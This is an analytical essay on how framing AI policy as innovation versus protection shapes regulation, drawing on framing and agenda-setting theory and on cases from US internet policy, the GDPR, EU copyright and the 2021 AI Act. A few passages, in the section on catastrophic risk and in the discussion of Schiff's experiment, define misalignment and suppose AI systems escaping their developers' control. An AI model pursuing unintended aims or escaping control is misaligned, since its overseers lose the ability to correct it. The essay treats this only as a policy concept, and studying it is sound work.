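# How framing AI policy as innovation versus protection shapes which risks get regulated

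## What a policy frame is and how its effect can be tested

When governments write rules for a new technology, companies and their allies usually warn that rules will slow progress and drive investment abroad, while campaigners and people who have suffered harm ask for protection. Disputes over copyright and online privacy have followed this pattern since the 1990s, and disputes over artificial intelligence (AI) now do too. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) observes that mainstream accounts treat AI policy as a zero-sum game between safety and innovation. It cites the US vice-president, JD Vance, who told a 2025 summit in Paris that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". It contrasts him with Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who warned that a European plan to loosen digital laws would "let loose unsafe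 AI systems".

Some of the gravest risks that researchers associate with AI do not fit easily into the debate over innovation versus protection. For example, a terrorist might use an AI system to build a biological weapon, or a system might escape the control of the people who run it. Political science offers some tools for testing whether framing policy in these terms changes what governments do about such risks.

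### Frames

A frame is a way of describing an issue that highlights some of its aspects. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), on which this definition is based, lists four functions of this selection: defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, passing moral judgement and suggesting a remedy. In Entman's example, American news coverage of the cold war, reporters presented foreign civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned their aggression and commended US support for the other side.

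Entman also retells an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same programmes by how many people would die, the certain option became "400 people will die", and only 22 per cent chose it.

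The people in that experiment saw both options, but in politics a frame can leave one out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Entman writes, American elites argued over whether to fight soon or try sanctions first, and tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists did not treat negotiation as news, few people supported it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. A risk that fits neither side of a debate about innovation and protection could be ignored in the same way.

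Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody, because readers bring their own ideas to what they read. He also calls the frame in a news story "the imprint of power", a trace of whoever won the contest to describe the issue. If a law is full of talk about innovation, that talk may therefore have shaped the law's content, or it may reflect who won that contest.

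### One testing duty, described three ways

Suppose a legislator proposes requiring any company that trains a very capable AI model to test it for dangerous abilities before release and send the results to a public body. Each row of the table describes this same duty differently.

| Description of the duty | Committee that would claim it | Experts it would call | Remedies close at hand |
|---|---|---|---|
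| A burden on start-ups | Small business or commerce | Founders, investors, economists who study regulation | Exemptions for small firms, voluntary standards, delay |
| Consumer protection | Consumer affairs or judiciary | Consumer groups, product-liability lawyers, injured customers | Warnings, fines, a right to sue |
| National security | Armed services or intelligence | Weapons scientists, cyber specialists, intelligence officials | Classified testing, export controls, security rules for laboratories |

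The case is invented, but Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues document the same pattern in real law. Legislators who think of AI as a product use the conformity checks of product-safety law, as in much of the European Union's AI Act. Comparisons with nuclear plants and aircraft lead to incident reporting and testing before release. Officials who see AI as a source of economic growth write industrial policy. Advocates know this and choose their forum accordingly, which political scientists call venue shopping.

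None of the committees in the table has an obvious reason to ask whether the model might pursue aims that nobody gave it. The weapons scientist looks for a model that would help an attacker, and the consumer lawyer looks for a customer who was hurt. Whoever writes the duty would have to include the question explicitly.

### Agendas, windows and non-decisions

The policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time. The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 how a problem gets onto it, and *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews his theory and its successors. Kingdon described three "streams" that mostly run separately: problems people have come to recognise, proposals experts have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the public mood. When the three meet, a policy window opens, which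 is often a fleeting opportunity, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis put it in their restatement of the theory. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) describes the resulting pattern, in which policy in most fields barely moves for years and then occasionally shifts a great deal as public understanding of a problem changes.

A shock does not open a window by itself. Signé reports the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that a shock's effect depends on whether the causes and harms are clear, whether the public already cares, and whether organised groups are ready to use it. Later versions of Kingdon's theory also separate getting onto the agenda from passing a law. A proposal emerges from an agenda window, and then party numbers and vetoes determine whether it becomes law in a decision window. A frame could matter at one of these stages and have little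 effect at the other.

Some issues never come up for a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that scholars who studied only open decisions missed half of politics. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), they wrote that a non-decision occurs when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations and the instruments of force, alone or together, prevent a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. A parliament that debates a testing duty and votes it down has therefore made a decision, whereas a non-decision occurs if nobody drafts the duty because everyone knows it would be rejected.

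Their example comes from a study of a small American town. Its school administrators had real grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that few professionals held office. They kept quiet, so no official ever turned them down.

One objection to studying non-decisions is that nobody can observe an event that did not happen. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the latent issue is visible, and so are the values and procedures that hold it back, even if the non-decision itself is not. In *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), Geoffrey Debnam objected that the concept lumps together covert control by particular people and a general bias for which no one in particular is responsible. This problem applies directly to AI policy, where a clause may be missing because a company quietly talked a minister out of it or because the ministry never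 thought of it, and the text looks the same either way.

### Catastrophic risk, misuse, misalignment and loss of control

In AI policy, catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage from AI, whether through misuse, accident or loss of control. Each law sets its own threshold. Misuse is harm caused by people who use an AI system for a bad purpose, such as building a weapon. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control is the legal and policy term for a system acting outside human control, and statutes usually address misalignment under this term. Either can occur without the other, since operators may catch a misaligned system and switch it off, and carelessness can put a system outside human control even if it is not misaligned. Laws on these subjects mostly apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose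 models of their time, which legislators often identify by the computing power used in training.

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has written that a misaligned superintelligent system would be dangerous because it was competent and had the wrong goals, even if it was neither evil nor conscious.

In a dispute about AI and copyright, a novelist whose book a company copied has a claim under statute and probably a writers' union to press it. A person whose data leaks has something similar in privacy law. Before misalignment causes harm, nobody can identify its victims, including the victims themselves, so they cannot organise. No established legal claim covers a system's having unintended aims. Two of Birkland's conditions for a shock to open a policy window, clear harm and a group ready to mobilise, are therefore weak from the start.

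Misuse, like misalignment, has no identified victim beforehand, but it has a culprit, and there are criminal laws and agencies to stop attackers. Officials can therefore move it into a security frame, which treats AI risk as a threat to the nation from hostile states, criminals or weapons. Misalignment arises from the developer's own training process, so the source of the danger is the firm that an innovation policy is meant to help.

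A risk can have advocates even if it has no identifiable victims. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, contend that existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something close to it, gets most of the attention while other risks get too little. They fear that frightened policymakers will adopt strict rules that discourage useful inventions. If they are right, laws written after 2023 should be strict and focus mainly on catastrophic risks. However, their evidence comes largely from newspapers and opinion essays, and press attention to a risk does not show that it is on the policy agenda.

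### Does safety cost innovation?

The claim that safety rules cost innovation is really a chain of premises, and people who reject it reject different links.

The innovation frame assumes that rules place a real burden on developers. James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Rules for Robots* (2023) that licensing AI products would reduce competition, especially from small firms and open-source projects. He adds that even disclosure can be burdensome if it brings intrusive audits or exposes trade secrets. Winter and Bullock (2026) reply in *Radical Optionality* that the burden depends on the rule. Their example is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. They estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.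 They concede that forcing companies to publish trade secrets hinders innovation, and that audits are more burdensome than reports.

A further premise is that such costs add up to a weaker technology industry. The most popular evidence for it is that Europe regulates more than the United States and has fewer technology giants. Vance drew that lesson in Paris when he told the European Union that it was "late to the race", as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) recounts. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, instead attributes the gap to differences in how easily firms can grow across a market, access to capital, bankruptcy law, immigration policy and the flexibility of labour markets. Her argument greatly weakens the transatlantic comparison, but it does not show that any particular rule imposes no costs. The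 European laws she examines also deal with privacy, competition and online content, not with dangerous abilities in frontier models.

The next premise is that the lost innovation would be worth more than the harm averted. Nuclear power is the standard parallel. In setting out the case against regulation, Winter and Bullock grant that barriers to nuclear energy have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution. Broughel puts the burden of proof on regulators, who should first show that a problem exists, with evidence that it is severe or systemic and not just a handful of anecdotes. This standard works well for biased hiring software, where analysts can count cases. A catastrophe that has not yet happened offers no cases, so the standard comes close to ruling out action in advance. Broughel does, however, say that existential risks deserve careful evaluation, and priority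 once somebody shows the danger to be large enough. He lists them last among twelve kinds of AI risk.

Defenders of the precautionary principle would shift the burden the other way. They argue that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs a large chance of a finite gain. Winter and Bullock are not persuaded, because powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and because restraint in democracies could leave the research to authoritarian states.

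Finally, the claim assumes that waiting is safe. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, advocates "permissionless innovation", under which the state enforces existing law and encourages voluntary standards. There is some historical support for his view. The US Congress legislated on home taping in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of that law obsolete. Winter and Bullock also cite this example, but they notice that confidence in waiting usually depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful. Nobody proposes permissionless innovation for nuclear weapons. A government that expects powerful AI systems has reason to start early, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

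This last disagreement seems to be the central one. People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology will find the trade-off plausible and the case for waiting strong, but no study of European start-ups will settle the matter for anyone who expects something closer to nuclear fission. The evidence supports claims about how particular safety rules affect innovation, but it falls well short of showing that safety slows innovation in general. Licensing or a moratorium would probably slow development, while requiring a short confidential report would hardly do so.

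The belief that regulation hinders innovation can shape policy even if it is false. Bradford holds that American lawmakers have traditionally accepted it, and she uses this to explain their reluctance to regulate. Defending safety rules on the grounds that they barely hinder innovation, as Winter and Bullock do, also has a political consequence, because it accepts that any safety rule must be judged by its effect on innovation.

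### Three explanations and what each predicts

According to the exclusion explanation, the innovation-versus-protection frame keeps catastrophic risk out of policymaking altogether. If so, we would expect first drafts written in that language to cover matters such as privacy, copyright and discrimination but not catastrophe, and officials to ignore consultation responses that raise it. The risk would enter only when officials changed the frame, for instance to security. A bill on catastrophic risk that legislators introduced and debated in the usual language of innovation would be evidence against this explanation.

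Experimental evidence already counts against a strong version of the claim that framing shapes which risks get regulated. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, and found that legislators engaged with an ethical framing of AI policy as readily as with an economic one. The result held regardless of party, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). However, showing interest in an email is very different from casting a vote, and "ethical" harm is a broader and more familiar category than catastrophe.

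Research on Congress suggests otherwise. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* distinguishes economic, geopolitical and ethical frames in the American debate. Signé reports that public attention on social media moved policymakers when it concerned the economic side of AI, but not when it concerned the ethical side. Legislators may be open to an argument from an organisation but not to the same argument from the public.

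According to the selection explanation, catastrophic risk can be regulated, but only through rules that seem to place little burden on innovation. If this is right, amendments should remove licensing, liability and approval before release between the first draft and the final text, but keep duties to publish or report and thresholds that spare small firms. Such a law could well include misalignment, since adding loss of control to the list of things a company must write about is only a small extra burden.

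The evidence partly fits this pattern. According to Winter and Bullock, most of the significant AI safety legislation enacted by April 2026 consists of transparency or reporting duties. They also think it likely that SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, was confined to models costing more than $100 million to train in order to reassure start-ups. *Looking through a policy window*, an earlier study of the US federal agenda, similarly found that AI ethics advocates won a great deal of attention, but their concerns were layered into a traditional innovation policy. Yet a mild law does not prove selection, because legislators may have favoured gathering information first on the merits, as Winter and Bullock do. Showing selection would require drafts from which a stronger provision was dropped because of an objection about cost.

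The remaining explanation is that lobbying money, party control and shocks decide the outcome, and the frame follows. If so, outcomes should change when a government changes or an incident occurs, even if the language of debate stays the same, and politicians should adopt a new vocabulary only after they have changed their position. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, looks for such partisan triggers in state AI policymaking, which at first appeared bipartisan. The federal reporting rule is a small example. It cost companies very little, so under the selection explanation it should have survived, but the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

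These explanations can overlap. A large company can spend money promoting a frame, and Signé cites work on technology firms that act as "problem brokers", drawing attention to some issues and away from others. Comparing governments helps to separate the explanations. If two governments run by different parties both use the language of innovation, but only one regulates catastrophic risk, the frame alone cannot explain the difference. If one party stays in office and its bills change only after a new description of the problem takes hold, the frame looks more important.

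### What the public record can and cannot prove

Successive versions of a bill are the best evidence of which risks were added or dropped, and when, but they seldom show why. A legislator may vote against a package because of one clause in it, or trade the vote for something unrelated. The versions also don't show proposals that nobody dared to draft. Bachrach and Baratz warned in *Two Faces of Power* that when a manoeuvre to keep an issue out succeeds completely, researchers cannot link it to any decision. Their example was the mayor of New Haven, who was good at guessing what a commission of local notables would accept. The commission never vetoed him. One scholar took this as a sign that the commission had no power, but Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might have had so much power that the mayor never risked a quarrel.

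Consultation responses partly fill the gap because they preserve requests that never became clauses. If hundreds of people ask a government to act on loss of control and its reply ignores them, researchers have found a latent issue of the kind that Bachrach and Baratz thought observable. *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, examines the consultation that the White House opened in early 2025 before writing its AI Action Plan. However, respondents to consultations are self-selected, and a business with a policy department can respond more easily than a private citizen. Companies can also say one thing in a published response and another in a meeting. According to Winter and Bullock, none of the AI companies that the federal reporting rule would have covered objected to the basic idea in the consultation on it. Open industry opposition is therefore a poor explanation for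 the rule's end, although companies may have objected privately.

Documents that reach legislators raise a similar difficulty. The U.S. Congress (2025) lists Bradford's article among the papers for a House hearing on 21 May 2025, along with letters and statements about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Her argument was therefore available to the members, but the list doesn't show whether any of them read it.

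Lobbying registers are official records in which lobbyists must report their clients and subjects and, in some places, their spending or meetings. A researcher can use them to establish that a company paid people to work on a particular bill and that the effort grew as a vote approached. If an entry gives only the bill's number, the researcher can't tell from it whether the client wanted to kill, weaken or pass the bill, or what the lobbyist said about innovation. Registers also don't record influence that occurs without any lobbying, such as when a minister drops a clause because she expects an industry to object.

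## Innovation against protection before ChatGPT, 1995–2022

In 1995 the European Union adopted a Data Protection Directive that gave people rights over information about themselves and restricted its transfer to countries without adequate safeguards. The United States chose a different course in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997), in which President Bill Clinton's White House set out how the government would treat business on the Internet. The Framework contains many of the arguments that companies and officials later made about AI.

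### Industry leadership and its exceptions

Under the Framework's principles, the private sector should lead and governments should avoid undue restrictions. Where governments had to act, their rules should be predictable, minimal and simple. Clinton's officials argued that technology moved so fast that laws would probably be out of date by the time they took effect. They also wrote that a strong motive for the strategy was to head off foreign taxes, licences and content restrictions. In a memorandum issued the same day, the White House directed departments and agencies to follow the principles.

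Officials preferred to address privacy through notice and choice. A company would disclose what data it collected and why, consumers would decide whether to deal with the company, and disclosure would "stimulate market resolution of privacy concerns". Officials cared about privacy partly for commercial reasons, since people who feared for their data would not shop online. They presented protection as a condition for growth, and many American officials would later write about trustworthy AI in the same way.

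The preference for industry leadership had exceptions. For copyright, the administration wanted treaties and legislation, and Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998. Officials doubted that children could understand a privacy notice, and they warned that government might have to act if industry did not. That same year, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires websites to get a parent's consent. Officials treated encryption as a security matter because criminals and terrorists could use it to hide their messages, so they kept some export controls and supported systems that would let police recover the keys.

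All of this came from one administration and one document, so the innovation-versus-protection frame cannot by itself explain why record companies got a statute while adult consumers got self-regulation. Organised interests better explain the copyright outcome. The encryption exception most resembles later AI policy, because a government that had promised to keep out of the market still intervened once it described the danger as hostile people misusing a tool.

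### Four thousand amendments

Each European government had written the 1995 directive into national law in its own way, and Greens/EFA's *EU General Data Protection Regulation* (2015) calls the result a privacy patchwork. In January 2012, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a single General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, steered the proposal through the European Parliament as its rapporteur.

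Members of the Parliament tabled 3,133 amendments in the lead committee alone. Horten (2013), in *EU data privacy law gets a whopping 3133 amendments*, reported that these filled 1,347 pages and were almost four times as many as an earlier package of telecoms laws had received. Agence Europe's *Vote postponed after 3133 personal data amendments introduced* reported that Albrecht put off the committee's vote by a month and mentioned another 300 to 400 amendments from each of the other committees. Moulonguet, in a College of Europe study of the Parliament's position, counts 3,998 in all. The campaign group EDRi, in its *Data protection series* (2013), gave a total of more than 4,000.

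Companies wrote some of these amendments. The Independent reported privacy campaigners' finding that several British members had copied proposals from Amazon, eBay and credit companies into between 22 and 25 per cent of their amendments. But the total number of amendments is a poor measure of business influence, because an amendment can strengthen a text as well as weaken it, and Albrecht said that small firms and consumer bodies had lobbied too. Horten called it simplistic to judge the affair by the scale of the lobbying alone in *EU privacy lobbying amendments* (2013). Businesses also had differing interests. Atikcan and Chalmers found in *Choosing lobbying sides* that a firm's main economic sector best explained which side it took, and that finance and retail firms had particular reasons to oppose the law because it imposed unusual costs on them. Firms also changed their arguments as the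 law advanced. *Shifting battlegrounds* (2026) compares all the lobbying documents from two consultations on the GDPR, obtained through a freedom of information request, and treats the two phases as distinct contests.

Albrecht's final report contained 207 amendments, according to *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2014). The Parliament approved its position in March 2014 by 621 votes to 10, and the EU adopted the law in 2016. The law strengthened people's rights to see, correct and delete their data, tightened the rules on consent and allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

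In *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, Laurer and Seidl (2021) call this outcome puzzling because powerful business groups had lobbied hard against stronger protection. They attribute much of it to data protection institutions, which had been shaping the reform since the 1990s. Moulonguet compares lobbying with other influences and gives most weight to the rapporteur and the lead committee, which was responsible for civil liberties. In June 2013, while the committee was still working, Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence agencies, and EDRi cited the revelations in its campaign that autumn.

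The GDPR is therefore evidence that money and warnings about innovation do not always keep protection out of law. Its supporters could cite a fundamental right in Article 8 of the EU's Charter, and they had sympathetic officials in relevant posts before the lobbying peaked. They also had a bill ready when the shock came. In 2013, people worried about catastrophic risk from AI had none of these advantages. The GDPR's protections were not permanently settled, and in 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of the law.

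### Who may copy

The EU's next major dispute of this kind was over copyright. Text and data mining means copying large amounts of text, images or other data so that software can find patterns. Copying usually requires the right-holder's permission, and researchers and companies complained that the law on mining was unclear. In 2016 the Commission proposed an exception for research organisations only. Technology firms wanted a wider one, while publishers preferred to sell licences.

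The EU settled the matter in two articles of its Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, adopted in April 2019. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions, such as libraries and museums, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Publishers cannot override this permission by contract. Article 4 extends mining to everyone, for any purpose, unless the right-holder opts out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable, for example in a website's metadata or terms and conditions.

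Legislators presented both articles partly as support for innovation. They feared that legal uncertainty would harm Europe's position in research, and wrote that the wider exception should encourage innovation in the private sector. They expected research mining to do right-holders little harm, so they advised against compensation for it. The opt-out in Article 4 also creates a market, because a publisher that opts out can sell a licence to a company that wants the material.

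In 2018 and 2019, the public mostly argued about a different article, which made platforms responsible for copyrighted material that their users uploaded. Text and data mining drew less attention, although companies now rely on Article 4 when they collect material to train AI models. Legislators had to decide who could copy, and they could do so without considering what a system trained on the copies might be able to do.

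### A claimant, a right and a bargain

These disputes had a common structure, even though their outcomes differed.

| Dispute | Who could complain | Right they could invoke | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US online privacy, 1997 | Consumers whose data a website collected | A reasonable expectation of privacy, with little federal statute behind it | Notice and choice, and later a parent's consent for children |
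| GDPR, 2012–2016 | Anyone whose data an organisation used | Data protection under the EU Charter | Consent or another legal ground, access, deletion and fines |
| Text and data mining, 2016–2019 | Authors, publishers and other right-holders | Control over copying | An exception for research, and an opt-out that makes paid licences possible |

In each case the law could identify the parties and let them bargain. A consumer could refuse, a publisher could reserve its rights, and a company could pay. Politicians could describe the result as a balance because each side had received something.

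Such a bargain does not work for catastrophic risk. A person can consent to the use of her own data, but she cannot consent to a risk of mass death for people who never dealt with the company. Opting out of a company's service would not protect her from a pathogen designed with its model. Compensation after the event works only if there are survivors to claim it and the company is rich enough to pay. Governments have other tools for these dangers, such as the licensing and compulsory insurance they use for nuclear power, but officials got no practice in using them from the privacy and copyright disputes. Officials who carried their habits from these disputes into AI policy would naturally look first for someone with a claim.

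### Innovation in American AI strategy

American officials began writing AI strategies in 2016. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as key AI strategy documents. They came mostly from executive agencies and ran to about 2,300 pages. He coded more than 4,100 relevant paragraphs for the problems, solutions, events and frames in them, then counted how many documents mentioned each subject and what share of the attention it received.

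Schiff found the ethics frame in almost as many documents as the innovation frame (57 and 59), but innovation was the most-used frame in 40 documents and ethics in 12. Geopolitics appeared in 37 documents and was the most-used frame in 4. Officials often put ethics in introductions and mission statements but said less about it when discussing specific measures. They also tended to justify it by its usefulness, as when the Commerce Department worried that suspicions of bias might slow the adoption of AI.

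The most common "problem" in the documents was how to realise AI's benefits. Concern for vulnerable people, human rights, fairness, inequality and value alignment made up about 16 per cent of the problems officials discussed. Value alignment, the fit between a system's behaviour and human values, is the category closest to misalignment. Schiff groups it with the social and ethical problems that challenge traditional innovation policy. Unlike misalignment, misuse by hostile actors was already part of the usual business of government in 2020, and Schiff classes it as a traditional problem, alongside security and the military.

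Schiff also looked for the events that officials cited as reasons to act. Nearly 96 per cent were traditional ones, such as technical advances or moves by rival states. Warnings from public figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were, in his words, "hardly present", and so were wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars. These documents therefore neglected both catastrophic risk and harms to real, identifiable people.

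One researcher did all the coding, and others might have coded the documents differently. Executive documents also leave out hearings, private meetings and lobbying. Schiff suggests three reasons for the pattern: officials prefer problems with a technical fix, some ethical demands go beyond what American policymakers will tolerate, and agencies interpret broad goals through the work they already do. For example, the highway safety agency already dealt with dangerous cars, but no agency was responsible for misalignment.

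American officials considered the extreme possibilities at least once. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2016 report by a committee of President Barack Obama's National Science and Technology Council, discussed AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. The committee agreed with experts who thought such systems were at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, and that the best preparation was to work on nearer risks to safety and security. The committee made this decision openly and gave a reason, so it is not an example of a non-decision. It relied on a forecast about technology and did not argue that precautions would hold back innovation too much.

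### What reached legislators

Congress might have responded to different pressures than executive agencies did. In a second study, Schiff compared about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag "#AI" with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to identify three frames, on innovation, ethics and international competition. He then used time-series models that allowed for trends to test whether a rise in one group's messages coincided with a rise in another's that week.

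| Frame in public messages | Change in congressional messages when public messages rose by one standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The results for all AI messages and for innovation meet that standard. Congress had a slight influence on the public, with changes of about 1 to 3 per cent. Another model that tracked the public, Congress and the newspaper together, allowing for delays of up to two weeks, gave a similar pattern.

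The result is weaker than it sounds. Members of Congress sent fewer than seven messages about AI in an average week, so the 20 per cent rise in messages about innovation comes to about half a message. The estimate for ethics is also positive, and the fact that only the innovation estimate is statistically significant does not show that the two effects differ. Schiff warns against a causal reading, since a news event could have influenced both the public and Congress. The share of Congress's AI messages that dealt with ethics grew from almost none to about half over the three years, but the study gives little evidence that the public on Twitter caused this growth.

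Schiff's analysis can show even less about catastrophic risk, because he had no separate frame for it. His ethics keywords include "safe", "human control", "misuse" and "humanity" as well as "privacy" and "bias", so a warning about extinction and a complaint about a biased hiring tool could both count as ethics. He notes that the Department of Homeland Security had identified a separate "Threat to Humanity" frame in 2017, and that an AI safety frame became more prominent in the 2020s.

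Schiff and Schiff's experiment gives firmer evidence about cause because they randomly assigned the message each state legislative office received. In late 2021 they wrote six versions of an email about AI. Each version stressed either technological competition or ethics, and offered a story, expert information or only background on the think tank that sent it. Their article for LSE describes one story about competition with China and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. They measured whether anyone in the office clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar that December.

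Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, compared with the background-only emails. These are relative increases, so they do not show what share of offices responded. Engagement was higher in better-resourced legislatures and among legislators from states that had not yet passed an AI law.

Emails about ethics did as well as those about competition, so legislators evidently paid attention to some concerns outside the innovation frame. But Williams, like the claimants in the privacy disputes, was an identifiable person who had been harmed, and the police had arguably violated his rights. Schiff and Schiff did not test a story about a system that might one day escape its developers' control, so the experiment does not show whether legislators would have opened that email as readily.

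Votes also divided legislators more than emails did. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, Chinnu Parinandi describes how he and his colleagues examined roll-call votes on 181 state AI bills, using data ending in 2022. They sorted the bills into consumer protection and economic development. Democrats and liberal legislators were more likely to support the consumer protection bills, and states passed less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising. Party and the economy therefore already mattered when, according to Jacobson and colleagues, AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan. The two categories match the two sides of the innovation-versus-protection frame, and a bill on loss of control would have had no category of its own.

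### Europe asks the public

The European Commission had more direct warning of extreme risks from its High-Level Expert Group on AI, to which it had appointed 52 people. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, gave five examples of critical concerns: systems that identify and track people, AI that hides the fact that it is not human, scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons and "potential longer-term concerns". Some members counted superintelligence among the longer-term concerns, while many others thought it unrealistic. The group still advised keeping such concerns in view, citing a risk-based approach.

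In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI, the kind of document it usually uses to present ideas before proposing a law. In it, the Commission promised an "ecosystem of excellence", meaning investment and research, and an "ecosystem of trust", meaning rules. These matched the two sides of the older debate, innovation and protection, but the Commission presented them as complementary, arguing that Europeans would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it.

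The public consultation on the White Paper ran until June 2020 and drew 1,215 contributions. Individuals sent 406, companies and business associations 352, civil society organisations (including trade unions and consumer groups) 160, academic and research institutions 152, and public authorities 73. Business sent more than twice as many responses as civil society organisations, but less than a third of the total.

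The Commission's questionnaire asked people to rate six concerns:

- AI may endanger safety.
- AI may breach fundamental rights.
- The use of AI may lead to discriminatory outcomes.
- AI may take actions for which nobody can explain the rationale.
- AI may make it harder for people who have suffered harm to obtain compensation.
- AI is not always accurate.

Respondents worried most about fundamental rights, which 90 per cent rated important or very important, and discrimination, at 87 per cent. Only 3 per cent thought existing law was sufficient.

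Catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control were not among the six concerns. Respondents who feared them could give safety a high score, but the White Paper's own example of a safety problem was a self-driving car that misidentifies an object on the road. They could also write in a text box or attach a paper, as more than 450 respondents did, but those comments were not counted in the headline percentages the Commission used to summarise public opinion. The choice of concerns is better evidence of exclusion than a missing clause in a law, because the expert group had raised longer-term risks with the Commission less than a year before. It does not show that officials left those risks out to spare industry, since five of the six concerns were about protecting people from harm or securing their redress, which a company that wanted no rules would not have welcomed.

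### The risk tiers of April 2021

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It sorted AI systems mainly by what people would use them for.

| Tier | Examples in the proposal | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring by public authorities, certain harmful forms of manipulation, most live facial recognition by police in public places | Prohibition |
| High risk | Safety parts of regulated products, and listed uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control | Risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight and a conformity check before sale |
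| Limited risk | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | Duty to tell people |
| Minimal risk | Most other systems, such as spam filters | No new duties, voluntary codes |

The idea of sorting by risk was much older than AI policy. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers thought that too much regulation was burdening industry. A regulator that ranks activities by risk can concentrate its staff on the riskiest and leave the rest alone. Supporters of the AI Act similarly promised that people would be protected from the most serious harms and that developers of low-risk systems would be free of regulatory burden.

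The Commission rejected an option that would have imposed the same duties on all AI. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The proposal also had a part on supporting innovation, which would have let firms test systems in "regulatory sandboxes" with a regulator's guidance. The innovation frame clearly influenced how widely the duties applied and how much they cost, but it is harder to show that it decided which dangers the Commission considered.

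The proposal's legal design explains much of what it left out. The Commission had borrowed the design from European product safety law, in which a manufacturer states a product's intended purpose and then checks whether the product is safe for that purpose. This suits a hiring tool, but a general-purpose model, which one company trains and thousands of others use for different things, has no single intended purpose and so no obvious risk tier. The proposal did not mention such models, although almost a year earlier OpenAI had published GPT-3, a language model that could perform many tasks without special training for each.

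The proposal dealt with misalignment no better. It defined an AI system as software that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives", which does not easily cover a system whose objectives nobody defined. The nearest provision, on human oversight, required developers of high-risk systems to let the person in charge interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. But the duty depended on the system's use, so it covered software that sorted job applications but not an experimental model inside a laboratory. The Commission could add high-risk uses later, but only within the eight areas already listed.

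Fry raises a deeper objection, drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black. To rank risks, a regulator must have some idea of how likely and how bad each harm would be, and for some AI technologies nobody can calculate either. Food inspectors can count bacteria in meat, but in 2021 there was no comparable test for loss of control over AI. Regulators who give attention in proportion to estimated risk will tend to give little to dangers they can't estimate, even if they have no wish to protect industry.

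The treatment of the expert group's five concerns helps to test these explanations. The 2021 proposal restricted biometric identification, required that users be told when they were talking to a chatbot, and banned social scoring by public authorities. It did not cover autonomous weapons, because it exempted systems for exclusively military purposes. Defence is largely a matter for national governments. Only the longer-term concerns received neither a rule nor an express exemption. The exclusion explanation predicts this gap, but product safety law and the belief that advanced AI was far away would have produced it too. The proposal cannot be used to test the selection explanation, because it had no provision on catastrophic risk that anyone could have weakened.

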